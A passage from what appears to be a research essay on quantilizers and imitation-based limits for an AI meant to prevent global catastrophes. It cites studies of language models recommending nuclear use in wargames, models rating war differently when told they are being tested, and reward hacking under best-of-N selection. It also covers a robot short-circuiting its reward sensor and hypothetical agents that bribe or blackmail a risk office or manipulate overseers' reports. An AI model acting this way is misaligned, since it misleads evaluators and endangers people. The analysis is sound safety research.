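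For a base distribution, the actions that the models never took matter as much. Eight of the options were concessions, starting with a minimal one, and no model chose any of them in about 650 decisions. The most accommodating action the models took was a return to the starting position, which they chose 6.9% of the time. By the rule of thumb used earlier for harmful actions, the true share of concessions is probably below 0.5%. Real leaders do make concessions. In the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev withdrew the Soviet missiles and Kennedy secretly promised to remove American ones from Turkey. A quantilizer built on these models would have little or no chance of choosing the kind of action that ended that crisis.

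The game may partly explain this. Every match had a winner, and in some scenarios backing down risked losing allies. Payne had no human players, so nobody knows how often experts would have made concessions under the same rules.

Jensen and colleagues found much more restraint. In their escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so differences between models can't fully explain the gap. Some of it arises because Jensen and colleagues counted answers, while the other study counted games. If turns were independent, a model with a 2% chance per turn would use nuclear weapons at least once in about 27% of games of average length, still far below 64%. The contest therefore probably made GPT-5.2 more aggressive than a single request for advice did.

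### How the prompt changes the official

If small changes in wording change what a model recommends, designers have many base distributions to choose from and no obvious way to tell which is the official's. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) measures how much one added sentence changes models' answers. Chupilkin asked 20 models to act as the leader of a country and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenarios covered all 32 combinations of high and low values for five factors: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Each model rated every scenario ten times, then ten more times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start.

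That sentence cut the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models gave lower ratings. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models without the sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 models with it. This shift happened mainly because success and domestic support lost influence. The evidence that models gave more weight to civilian deaths was mixed.

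| What changes | Measure | Before | After | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence says that the model is being tested | Average willingness to start a war, out of 100 | 20.7 | 7.3 | Chupilkin |
| The scenario has a deadline | Share of GPT-5.2's games with tactical nuclear use | 17% | 100% | Payne |
| The model advises North Korea instead of the United States | Share of answers with a nuclear threat or strike | 10% | 31% | Jensen and colleagues |
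| Sentences say that the state's survival is at stake and mention a strategic nuclear strike | Change in the same share for DeepSeek | – | +8.3 points | Jensen and colleagues |

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

Some of this variation is realistic, since officials also behave differently under a deadline and North Korea's nuclear policy differs from America's. In a sample of the answers, Jensen and colleagues found that models often reasoned from a state's actual commitments. A quarter of the sampled answers written for China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. A model that ignored such things would imitate officials less accurately. But the catastrophe-prevention role belongs to no state, so the model has no real policy to reason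 from, and whoever writes the prompt must choose whom it should imitate.

Chupilkin's result raises a different problem, because designers have to estimate h by testing. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.1% of a model's answers are harmful when the prompt mentions a test, and 2% are harmful in use. At q = 0.02, a designer relying on the test would expect at most 5% of the quantilizer's actions to be harmful, but all of them could be. Leaving out any mention of a test would help only if the model had no other way to recognise one. Chupilkin points out that his experiment shows only that the answers depend on what the prompt says is being examined, and doesn't show deception.

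These studies also tested models trained to be helpful and harmless, so the answers reflect people's writing only indirectly. A model trained only to predict text would be closer to Jermyn's proposal, but its answers would also draw more directly on thrillers, exposés and memoirs, which portray officials as more exciting than they are at work.

### How many answers to draw

Even with a good model of officials, an agent can search too hard. The evidence comes mostly from best-of-N, which returns the top scorer among N answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how its results depend on N, on the quality of the score and on coverage. They measure coverage by a number C, which is large when the base distribution rarely produces good answers. In the simplest case, where answers are either good or bad, C is 1 divided by the share that are good. Let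 ε be the typical error of the score on answers drawn from γ, on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, best-of-N falls short of the good answers by at most

C/N + ε·√N.

As N grows, the first term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer, while the second grows because the sample is also more likely to contain an answer that the score badly overrates. The table gives the sum for ε = 0.01, capped at 1, the largest possible loss.

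| N | One answer in 10 is good (C = 10) | One in 100 is good (C = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 |

A score with an average error of 0.01 can still be badly wrong about a rare answer. Suppose the score is perfect except on one answer in 10,000, which gets the highest possible score when it deserves the lowest. The root-mean-square error ε is then exactly 0.01. An agent that draws 100 answers has about a 1% chance of drawing the bad one and returning it, but with 10,000 draws the chance rises to 63%.

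Poor coverage makes this worse, because the agent has to draw more answers to find a good one. In the table, the lowest loss with C = 100 is twice the lowest with C = 10. A better way of choosing among the answers can't remove the problem. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method there are cases where the loss is at least a quarter of ε·√C. Useful actions are likely to be rare among those a model generates for the catastrophe-prevention role, so C would be high.

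Their experiments show the same pattern. They had a small model, Phi-3-Mini, draw 8,192 answers to each school mathematics problem. Choosing among the answers with the weakest of four scoring models reduced accuracy by about 6% compared with taking a single answer, while choosing with the strongest raised it by about 13%. They also propose an alternative that penalises straying from the base distribution, and prove that its guarantee doesn't weaken as more answers are drawn.

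A quantilizer already has some of this protection. In best-of-N, drawing more answers always makes the selection stronger, but a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the best tenth whether it draws 100 answers or 100,000. Extra answers only make it a more accurate quantilizer. In the example of the one bad answer in 10,000, it would return that answer about 0.1% of the time however many answers it drew.

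The designers still have to choose q, and Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) study a closely related choice in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They prove that, under certain conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. In the case that matters here, it rises to a peak and then falls, even though the score keeps rising. They compare the fall to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often whoever overestimated the item most. Because there is only one peak, an algorithm can find it efficiently, but it needs examples whose true quality is known as well as their score. Developers can get these for mathematics problems. For an official who might prevent or cause the end of civilisation, the examples would have to come from simulations or much smaller emergencies.

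Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, defend best-of-N, the simpler method. They argue that people usually judge language models by comparing pairs of answers, so the natural measure is the win rate, or how often one answer beats another. They prove that best-of-N is optimal by this measure if developers choose N well, though too large an N still reduces quality. They also note that well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better than the more complicated alternative in the earlier experiments. Win rate is a reasonable standard for a chatbot but a poor one for preventing catastrophes, because it ignores how much is at stake in each comparison. For example, an official who does slightly better than a rival in 99 crises and starts a nuclear war in the hundredth has a win rate of 99%.

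## What a human record cannot show about a new and more powerful role

Any base distribution would be drawn from the actions of people who had less power than the catastrophe-prevention role would give an AI. The role might also require actions that no human has ever taken. A longer or more honest record would not fix either problem.

### Measures no official has taken

Suppose designers want the agent to be able to close every company in the world that makes DNA to order for a month while investigators look for a customer who is assembling a virus. No official has ever ordered this, so its probability under γ is zero, and a quantilizer will never do it, even if nothing else would work.

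The designers could add the order by hand at a low probability, but Carey proves that this removes the guarantee. Suppose an agent gives a 1% probability to an action that nobody in the record took, and that this action does hidden harm M while no other action does any. The average hidden harm under γ is zero however large M is, so the record places no limit on M or on the agent's expected hidden harm, which is M/100.

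Whether an action is missing from the record depends partly on how finely the designers describe it. "Order an emergency closure" is common in the record, but that description leaves out the scale of the closure. With a fine enough description, nearly every order is new. Carey points out that when actions form a continuum, each exact action has zero probability under the base distribution γ. Any method that picks a single best action then has no guarantee, even if it favors actions that resemble human ones. A quantilizer can still sample from a range of actions, but its designers have to decide which untried orders are similar enough to recorded ones to include.

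An imitation model usually gives untried measures some probability. Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent which stays close to such a model avoids only what the person would definitely never do, according to the model. They would prefer an agent that avoids anything the person might never do. They acknowledge that in the extreme case a model this cautious rules out every action. A role without precedent could come close to that case.

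*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a cautious learner that can ask for help. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the learner asks the person to choose. In a toy example, the person picks the kind of restaurant that three fussy clients of a travel agency would like. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the learner asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit.

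The travel agent knows her clients' tastes, but if the learner asked an official about closing every DNA company, the official would also be guessing, because he or she would never have faced the question. It may still be better for a person to make that guess, since other people could object to it, even though no record would support it.

### When an AI has more power than the people it copies

The human record shows harm done by people whom courts, rivals, delays and refusals often restrained. The advice to return Bihar to mass vaccination, for example, could have done far more harm if no minister had been able to overrule it.

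Let c_H(a) be the hidden cost of an action in human hands, and c_A(a) its hidden cost in the AI's. The cost bound works for any cost that is never negative, so it holds for c_A, but the record measures only c_H. If c_A is at most m times c_H for every action, then

Σ Q(a)·c_A(a) ≤ (m/q) · Σ γ(a)·c_H(a).

The bound grows by a factor of m. With q = 0.1 and m = 50, the AI's expected hidden cost could be 500 times the average in the record, instead of 10 times.

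Suppose a drug regulator suspends sales of a common blood thinner for 30 days because some batches may be contaminated. The country has 1% of the world's patients, its hospitals import substitutes, and ten patients die because they can't get the drug. An AI then issues the same order everywhere at once. Countries can no longer import enough substitutes from one another, so more people die than the 1,000 we would get by multiplying ten by 100. If 500 patients die for every 1% of the world's patients, the total is 50,000, which is 5,000 times the original ten, so m is at least 5,000. In the following table, these suspensions make up 1% of base actions and all other actions are harmless.

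| | One agency | Everywhere at once |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per suspension | 10 | 50,000 |
| Average deaths per base action | 0.1 | 500 |
| Cost bound at q = 0.1 | 1 | 5,000 |

If suspensions score highest, the quantilizer chooses one 10% of the time and reaches the bound in both columns.

Now suppose the first country had enough substitutes and nobody died. Then c_H is zero, but the worldwide order still kills 50,000 people. Any multiple of zero is zero, so whatever value of m designers chose, they would calculate a bound of zero for an agent that kills 5,000 people per decision on average. When a country copes well with its officials' mistakes, designers can learn less from its record about what those mistakes would do without such protection.

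A partial repair is to assume that c_A is at most m times c_H plus a constant b. The bound then becomes (m/q) times the average recorded cost, plus b, which isn't multiplied by 1/q. But b has to cover the most harm that an apparently harmless action could do if the AI took it, and the record contains no estimate of that.

Some costs might fall, because an AI would not need bribes or take revenge for a dead comrade, and much of the hidden cost of peacekeeping came from how soldiers behaved. But the AI would probably still need people to carry out many of its orders. Also, m has to cover the action whose cost grows most, so lower costs for other actions don't reduce m.

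Pure imitation has this problem too. Cohen and colleagues prove in a 2021 paper that if an event would be extremely unlikely with a person in charge throughout, a similar event is also unlikely with the AI that imitates them in charge. The proof requires a "fair" environment, where an action has the same effect whoever takes it. They doubt that imitation achieves anything when an action's effect depends on who takes it. An AI with worldwide authority would not be in a fair environment. A government might accept a suspension order from its own regulator but defy the same order from the AI, or there might be no court that could hear its appeal.

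Designers could bring m close to 1 by giving the AI one agency's territory and waiting periods and letting the same courts overrule it, but the AI would then be doing that agency's job. MIRI mentions another idea from Taylor's paper, "targeted-impact" quantilization, which requires low impact only in a specified domain. The AI might be free to act against pathogens, for example, as long as it had little effect on courts and governments. Designers would still have to know in advance which effects to restrict.

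### Greater reach brings different problems

More power also changes which decisions the agent has to make. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studies when a person should delegate decisions to an agent while unsure of its values, its accuracy and its reach, meaning the acts available to it. An agent with greater reach faces different problems, so the person has to compare how well she would do on the problems she faces with how well the agent would do on the problems it faces.

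In one example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, and each opens a box if its expected payoff is at least zero. Their score is the average loss from their mistakes, including good payoffs they missed, minus the average gain from boxes they were right to open, so a lower score is better. Alice has access to three boxes and scores 2.56 − 2.67 = −0.11. Bob has access to those three and two more that always pay, and he scores 1.53 − 3.10 = −1.57. Alice should therefore let Bob decide, even if he charges a small fee, although he reasons exactly as she does.

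Herrmann and colleagues note that reach can also make things much worse. Changing one of Bob's extra boxes is enough to reverse the answer. Suppose the box that always paid 5 still looks worth 5 to Bob, but Alice loses 15 if he picks it, because his score omits some harm. His result becomes 4.53 − 2.10 = 2.43, and Alice should keep the decision.

A quantilizer can face a worse mix of problems than humans did, even if γ is accurate in every situation and each action does the same harm whether the AI or a human takes it. Suppose officials respond to an ordinary tip about a suspicious laboratory with actions whose hidden harm averages 0.01 deaths, and to a standoff with a nuclear power with actions whose hidden harm averages 1,000. If one in 10,000 of an agency's decisions is about a standoff, its overall average is about 0.11 deaths. An AI with the authority to inspect every country would provoke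 more standoffs. If they made up one decision in 100, the average would be about 10 deaths, and the bound at q = 0.1 would rise from 1.1 deaths per decision to 100.

Herrmann and colleagues also prove that being willing to delegate any decision at all requires near-perfect alignment, whereas delegating a particular kind of decision may require much less. The theorem doesn't apply directly to a quantilizer, because their agents maximise expected value and a quantilizer doesn't. But the catastrophe-prevention role is much closer than most jobs to one in which any decision could be delegated. They suggest that people could learn through trial and error when to delegate, but concede that this becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

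### Benefits that the score misses

The cost bound also assumes that unscored effects are never good. Suppose half of the base actions secretly save 100 lives each and the other half secretly cause 100 deaths each. The average hidden effect is zero, so the record looks harmless. If the harmful half scores higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses only from that half, and each action it takes causes 100 deaths.

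Carey studies such cases with what he calls a robust reward problem. An action's true value is U(a) + I(a), where U is the score and I is the hidden effect, positive if good and negative if harmful. The designers know U and have demonstrations from people, which here supply γ. They don't know I, but they assume that its average under γ is at least −k, because a teacher may leave things out of the instructions but should not often get them wrong when demonstrating the task. Carey then asks which strategy has the best guaranteed performance over every hidden effect that satisfies this assumption.

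The answer depends on how good or bad hidden effects can be. In this table, E_Q[U] is the quantilizer's average score and E_γ[U] is the average score under the base distribution.

| Hidden effects | Best guarantee | Guaranteed average value |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit at most c, harm unlimited | Quantilizer | E_Q[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| Harm at most d, benefit unlimited | Imitation or maximising, depending on the numbers | E_γ[U] − k for imitation; highest U − d for maximising |
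| Both unlimited | Imitation | E_γ[U] − k |

The first row follows from the ordinary cost bound. Since I is at most c, the quantity c − I is never negative and can serve as a cost. Its average under γ is at most c + k, so its average under the quantilizer is at most (c + k)/q. Rearranging gives the guarantee in the table. Taylor's original result is the case where c = 0. In that case, with k = 1 life and q = 0.1, the guarantee allows an average hidden loss of up to 10 lives. If hidden benefits can be as large as 10 lives (c = 10), it allows a loss of up to 100.

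The third row is the most restrictive. Any strategy other than imitation takes some action more often than people do and another less often. If the first action does enormous hidden harm and the second does enough hidden good to offset it in the human record, the demonstrations still look acceptable, but the new strategy can be arbitrarily bad. The guarantee therefore no longer holds after even slight selection.

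### Which assumption fits preventing catastrophes

Actions that prevent catastrophes can have very large hidden benefits. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly told his superiors it was a false alarm. A score based on the satellite data would have ranked his report near the bottom, even though it may have helped prevent a nuclear war. In the human record's average, the benefits of actions like this one offset the harm from others, but a quantilizer could discard the beneficial actions and keep the harmful ones.

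Hidden benefits have a limit, but it is too high to be useful. If an action could secretly save all 8 billion people alive, c is 8 billion. At q = 0.5, the term c(1 − q)/q is also 8 billion, so the guarantee for a quantilizer that keeps half of the base distribution allows everyone to die. The third row therefore fits the role as a whole best. The first row may fit narrower tasks, such as choosing how to search a village for smallpox, where an unscored benefit is unlikely to be enormous.

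The theorems assume the worst possible arrangement of hidden effects. If hidden effects are unrelated to the score, selection leaves their average unchanged. The third row shows only that the average in the record can't rule out a quantilizer doing badly. Pure imitation also has a weakness, because it is guaranteed only to do about as well as the officials it copies. If Bostrom's hypothesis is right, that would eventually not be enough.

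Designers also have to decide whether selection improves answers enough to justify weakening the guarantee. *From Curiosity to Caution* calculates the largest possible gain in a simple model where the true quality of answers follows a bell curve. With a perfect judge, picking the best of N answers gains at most √(2 log N) standard deviations over the average. As N rises from 10 to 1,000, that limit rises from 2.1 to 3.7, while the largest factor by which selection can multiply the probability of a harmful answer rises from 10 to 1,000. Selection may help more in catastrophe prevention than a bell curve suggests, since a few actions probably remove far more risk than the rest.

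### Quantilizers in three games

Carey tested quantilizers in three computer games in 2019. In each, the score that the agent received differed from the true reward.

| Game | Recorded plays | Score given to the agent | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley | 901 | How far right the car is | Finishing quickly |
| Hopper: move a one-legged robot | 3,835 | How far the robot leans forward | Distance travelled and time upright |
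| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Points, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers |

Carey ranked the recorded plays by the agent's score and trained small neural networks to copy the best ones, with cut-offs as strict as q = 0.01. He compared these quantilizers with a network that copied all the plays and with agents trained by reinforcement learning to maximise the score. In all three games, the quantilizers did better than the maximisers, which got a high score but a low true reward. The maximisers' car, for example, stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish, and their robot leaned forward and fell over.

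Quantilizers compared less favourably with imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than imitation, but those with looser cut-offs were not clearly better. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory gave a guarantee only in Video Pinball, because the hidden effect there was always a penalty.

One likely reason is a shortage of data, since the top 1% of 380 pinball games is only about four games. Stricter selection didn't clearly raise the pinball score itself, so the networks probably failed to reproduce the plays they were meant to copy. Carey notes that a quantilizer trained on samples only approximates the one in the theorems. Modern models would learn more from the same plays, but useful actions in the catastrophe-prevention role are also rare, and nobody could repeat the role to collect more of them.

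### Human moves chosen by a stronger player

In these games, the score itself was wrong. A quantilizer might also predict the results of an action much better than people can. In chess, engines sometimes win with moves that people think are bad. An engine limited to moves that people would make could still beat them all by choosing among those moves more accurately.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a search program penalised for straying from a model of human play. In chess and Go, the program played better than the human model alone and predicted people's moves more accurately. In a version of the board game Diplomacy without negotiation, a related method predicted human moves as well as imitation did and played much better. These results show that a program can play better while remaining human-like, but they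 don't test safety, because the score in such games captures everything that matters.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, proposed a way to use this room safely. While working on a task, a person regularly reports how likely they are to succeed if they continue alone. The AI quantilizes over what the person might do in the next short period, scoring each option by the report it expects at the end of that period, and then repeats the process. In chess, it would keep steering towards positions that the player considers good but would need luck to reach.

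A critic replied that people might approve of a move for the wrong reason. The best moves by both human and machine standards may often be ones whose consequences people misjudge. The critic imagined an AI that wants to turn off the stars until the universe is colder. If people forbid anything frightening, the AI can look for a way to do it that doesn't frighten them. Kosoy answered that a quantilizer is unlikely to do this if the person almost certainly wouldn't. The critic objected that turning off the stars is an outcome, which a series of ordinary actions might produce.

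Kosoy then pointed out that the AI in the proposal doesn't pursue a distant goal of its own, because the person's report at the end of each period determines the score. The critic accepted this but noted that the proposal relies heavily on those reports. A chess player can usually tell whether a position has improved. It is much harder to tell whether closing every DNA company for a month has made civilisation safer, and no one has the experience to judge.

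The proposal also works best when failure isn't imminent. Kosoy counts any corruption of the person's reports, including manipulation by the AI, as failure at the task. If an official correctly estimates a 1% chance of failing within a week when working alone, the chance of corruption that week is at most 1%, and at q = 0.1 the AI can raise it to at most 10%. In an emergency, the official might estimate the chance of failing that week at 20%, and the bound at q = 0.1 is then 100%, so the reports no longer provide any guarantee.

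## Combining reference actors and dividing the job

Regulators seldom do grave harm, but they can't stop people who ignore them. Intelligence agencies can stop such people, but they have also committed grave abuses. A designer might therefore combine the records of several groups, or give each part of the job to an agent that copies people who have done that part. The designer could also let the agent decline to act when its guarantee is too weak. Researchers have studied versions of all these ideas, but mostly for language models or small artificial worlds, so the figures for officials in the examples are invented.

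### Mixing the records

The simplest combination is a weighted average. Suppose a base distribution is 90% regulators and 10% intelligence officers. Only 0.1% of the regulators' actions score high, compared with 20% of the officers', because officers can act against people who refuse to cooperate. High-scoring actions then make up

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 0.09% + 2% = 2.09%

of the mixture. A quantilizer with q = 0.0209 keeps exactly these actions, and about 96% of them come from the officers.

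Adding the regulators barely improves the guarantee either. If 2% of the officers' actions are harmful and none of the regulators' are, 0.2% of the mixture's actions are harmful, and the bound at q = 0.0209 is 9.6%. Using the officers alone with q = 0.2 would select the same kind of high-scoring actions, with a bound of 10%.

Giving the officers much less weight does reduce their share, but the cut-off then has to be stricter to exclude useless actions.

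| Weight on officers | Cut-off that keeps only high-scoring actions | Officers' share of choices | Most that selection can multiply any action's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0209 | 96% | 48 |
| 1% | 0.0030 | 67% | 334 |
| 0.1% | 0.0012 | 17% | 834 |

In the last row, a regulator's rare mistake can become hundreds of times more likely if it scores well.

A designer could instead fix each group's share of the selected actions by choosing a regulator nine times out of ten and an officer otherwise, then ranking only the chosen actor's actions. This keeps the officers at 10%. But at q = 0.2, 99.5% of the choices copied from regulators would be useless, because so few of their actions work.

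Mixing reference actors improves coverage, since an action gets some probability if any of the actors takes it. For the same reason, the mixture also gives some probability to every actor's abuses. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, point out that an ordinary mixture is vulnerable to a single unsafe source, and they study less vulnerable ways of combining sources.

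### Keeping only what every actor does

One alternative is to give each action the smallest probability that any source gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. Dividing each by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution. In the following example, regulators and intelligence officers respond to the laboratory that has ordered ingredients for a pathogen.

| Response | Regulators | Officers | Smaller of the two | Divided by Z = 0.5 |
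|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raid the site without a warrant | 0 | 4% | 0 | 0 |
| Secretly replace the shipment | 0 | 26% | 0 | 0 |
| Seize the shipment under a court order | 5% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Send inspectors | 15% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Write to the laboratory | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| File the report and do nothing | 40% | 60% | 40% | 80% |

With the scores used earlier, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would always seize the shipment under a court order. In an equal mixture of the two sources, the warrantless raid would still rank first and get 20% of the probability.

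Kalai and colleagues don't rank outputs by a score, but combining their idea with a quantilizer takes only a few steps. Write m(a) for the smallest probability that any source gives to action a. The quantilizer can multiply the shared distribution m(a)/Z by at most 1/q, and m(a) is no larger than γᵢ(a), the probability under source i. So for every source,

Q(a) ≤ m(a)/(qZ) ≤ γᵢ(a)/(qZ).

Multiplying by the hidden cost c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

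Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/(qZ)) · Σ γᵢ(a)·c(a).

This holds for every source, including the one with the lowest expected hidden cost, so the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most that source's cost divided by qZ. The designers don't have to know which source it is.

The rule favors overlap because a high probability in one record doesn't help an action unless its probability in the others is also reasonable. This removes harms peculiar to one actor, along with that actor's best ideas. Kalai and colleagues accept this loss because an unusually good source could also be the malicious one. Their example is a random number generator that an American standards body adopted because it looked like the best design available. Years later it turned out to contain a backdoor planted by the National Security Agency.

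Combining sources doesn't remove harms that all of them share. Kalai and colleagues expect their method to work better against a backdoor planted in one model than against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), because some jailbreaks work on many models. Officials also have failings in common, such as neglecting people who can't complain.

The result is useless when the sources overlap too little. In the example, Z = 0.5 and q = 0.1, so the expected hidden cost is at most 20 times that of the better source. With Z = 0.001, it could be as much as 10,000 times. If the sources have nothing in common, Z is zero and there is no distribution to sample from. Adding another source can lower Z but never raise it. The actions that officials in very different jobs share may also be mostly paperwork and waiting. In the table, doing nothing makes up 80% of the shared distribution.

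The overlap depends on how finely designers describe the actions. Kalai and colleagues warn that two harmless language models may hardly overlap on long answers, because they would word them differently. They expect more overlap on yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified outputs such as chemical formulas. Designers could also give officials a short list of options. But if one option is "search the site", an inspector's visit and a soldier's raid would count as the same action.

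A less demanding rule uses the median probability instead of the smallest. With three sources, an action then needs support from only two, so one timid source can't rule it out. This works only if a majority of the sources are safe and those safe sources overlap. If the three sources were regulators, intelligence officers and peacekeepers, designers would have to be confident that at least two were safe to copy.

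### One actor for each task

Designers could divide the catastrophe-prevention role into the six tasks listed earlier, from vetoing technologies to removing a hazard everywhere, instead of combining whole records. One quantilizer would copy the smallpox teams when searching for an outbreak, another would copy nuclear inspectors, and so on. Each quantilizer would then face situations its reference actor has faced, at least while the tasks stay small.

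The problem is that each quantilizer selects separately. If n quantilizers each make an action up to 1/q times as likely, a particular sequence of n actions can become (1/q)ⁿ times as likely. With q = 0.1 and n = 6, the sequence can become a million times as likely.

Suppose each of six officials has a 10% chance of taking the most forceful step available:

- banning a line of research
- entering a laboratory by force
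- watching everyone who works there
- detaining them
- keeping a rival state from intervening
- destroying the laboratory's stocks.

Suppose six officials each have a one in ten chance of taking a particular step. If they decide independently, the chance that all six take their steps is one in a million. But six quantilizers with q = 0.1, each based on one of these officials, will take all six steps every time if those steps score highest. Each step may be defensible, but together they could leave nobody able to object.

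The exponent matters when harm comes from the combination of actions. If each action does separate harm and earlier choices don't change later situations, the harms add up, and the expected total is at most 1/q times the total for the people copied, however many choices there are.

Keeping the overall factor at 10 over six choices would require a cut-off of about 0.68 for each choice, since 0.68 to the sixth power is about 0.1. Over 100 choices, the cut-off would have to be about 0.98, so the agent could discard only the worst 2% of actions each time.

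The designers could instead rank complete six-step plans and select once, which keeps the factor at 1/q. Cohen and colleagues similarly advise developers of language models to consider the total divergence from the base model, not the divergence per word. But nobody has a record of complete plans for this role, so the designers would have to assemble plans from the records of people who never worked together, and they couldn't tell from those records what the combinations would do. For example, a plan that combined the regulators' power to close a company with the officers' secrecy would give the owners no way to appeal.

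Someone also has to decide which task each case belongs to. If the agent assigns cases by score, it will tend to send difficult ones to the quantilizer that copies the most forceful actor, as happens with the mixture.

A guarantee that holds for one choice can fail over many, as research on language models shows. Kalai and colleagues built on *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023), which proposes a standard that limits how much any one copyrighted work can influence a model's output. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can meet this standard and still let people copy a work word for word. The standard protects against copying from a single prompt that doesn't depend on the training data, but it guarantees nothing over many prompts.

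### Limiting a whole sequence of choices

Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilization to sequences in a method she calls quantilal control. The agent moves between a finite number of states, and each state s has a known reward R(s) and an unknown penalty. A policy, or rule for choosing actions, determines the share of time the agent spends in each state, with later times usually counting for less. Z_π(s) is that share under the agent's policy π, and Z_σ(s) is the share under the reference actor's policy σ.

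The designers assume that the reference actor's average hidden penalty is at most some number η. In the worst case, as *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018) explains, the entire penalty falls on the one state that the agent has made relatively most common. Kosoy's agent therefore chooses the policy that maximises

average reward − η · max over s of Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s).

The penalty uses one ratio for the whole history instead of a new factor of 1/q at every step. This helps with the temptation to keep emergency powers for one more month. Suppose officials hold such powers 0.1% of the time, and an agent that kept renewing them would hold them half the time. The ratio is then 500. With η = 0.01, the penalty is 5, so the agent would refuse to renew the powers if they raised its average reward by only 3.

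Kosoy shows that linear programming, a standard method for optimising under constraints, can find the best policy exactly. But the designers need a complete model of the states and of how actions lead from one to another. If harm depends on the order of past actions, each state must also record that order, which greatly increases the number of states.

The method also forbids the agent from entering any state that the reference actor never enters, because Z_σ(s) is then zero. "An AI has authority over every laboratory on Earth" is such a state, so the agent could not take the job. Describing the state more loosely, as "an official has authority over a laboratory", would allow the agent to take the job but would hide the difference in power.

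*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) defines quantilizing agents without using a record of human actions. In its model, some states are corrupt, which means the agent observes the wrong reward there. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. The simplest quantilizing agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold δ, and stays there.

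They prove that when rewards range from 0 to 1, this agent's average reward with the best threshold falls short of the ideal by at most 1 − (1 − √x)², where x is the fraction of states that are corrupt. This bound is about 0.06 if 0.1% of states are corrupt and about 0.53 if 10% are. The proof assumes that good states are common, that the agent can stay in any state, and that it can never get trapped. An agent for preventing catastrophes could not visit every state to learn about it, because some states are catastrophes.

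In most problems an agent can't stay in one good state, so it has to choose among policies. Picking at random from the policies with the highest observed reward may not help, because many of them may get their reward from the same corrupt state. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 highest-scoring plans for reducing catastrophic risk work by taking control of the office that estimates the risk. Some may use bribery and others blackmail or legal appointment, but a random choice from the 1,000 will nearly always corrupt the estimate.

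Everitt and colleagues solve this by grouping states instead of counting policies.

1. Estimate how much observed reward each policy gets from each state.
2. Match policies with sets of states that supply enough of their reward. No two sets may overlap. If there are several ways to do this, choose the one that covers the most states.
3. Pick a state at random from all the sets and follow the policy matched with its set.

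The risk office now counts once, no matter how many plans lead to it. Policies that get reward from many states are also more likely to be chosen. This is sensible because those states are unlikely to all be corrupt. Everitt and colleagues say the procedure is for theoretical purposes only, since it requires estimating the value of every policy. Its guarantee is also weak if the agent spends most of its time travelling between good states.

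They tested quantilizing agents on a small grid with one corrupt tile, which appeared to be worth 1 but was really worth 0, and up to four good tiles worth 0.9. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs.

| Good tiles | Ordinary learning agent | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

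The ordinary agent spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizers did much better on average, and did best when there were several good tiles, but their results varied widely between runs. The catastrophe-prevention role may resemble the first row more, because there may be few honest ways to score highly.

### Declining to act

An agent can do nothing when its guarantee is weak, and Taylor proposed a rule for this in 2016. If the score differs from an action's true value by at most k on average under γ, a quantilizer with cut-off q has a guaranteed value of its average score minus k/q. The agent uses the q with the highest guarantee, and acts only if that guarantee is above zero, the value of doing nothing.

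The next table applies the rule to the first pathogen example, where officials raided the site 2% of the time. It assumes that scores and hidden harm are in the same units.

| Average error k | q = 1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.1 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 2.0 | Act, with q = 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.0 | −3.0 | Act, with q = 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −4.0 | −13.0 | Do nothing |

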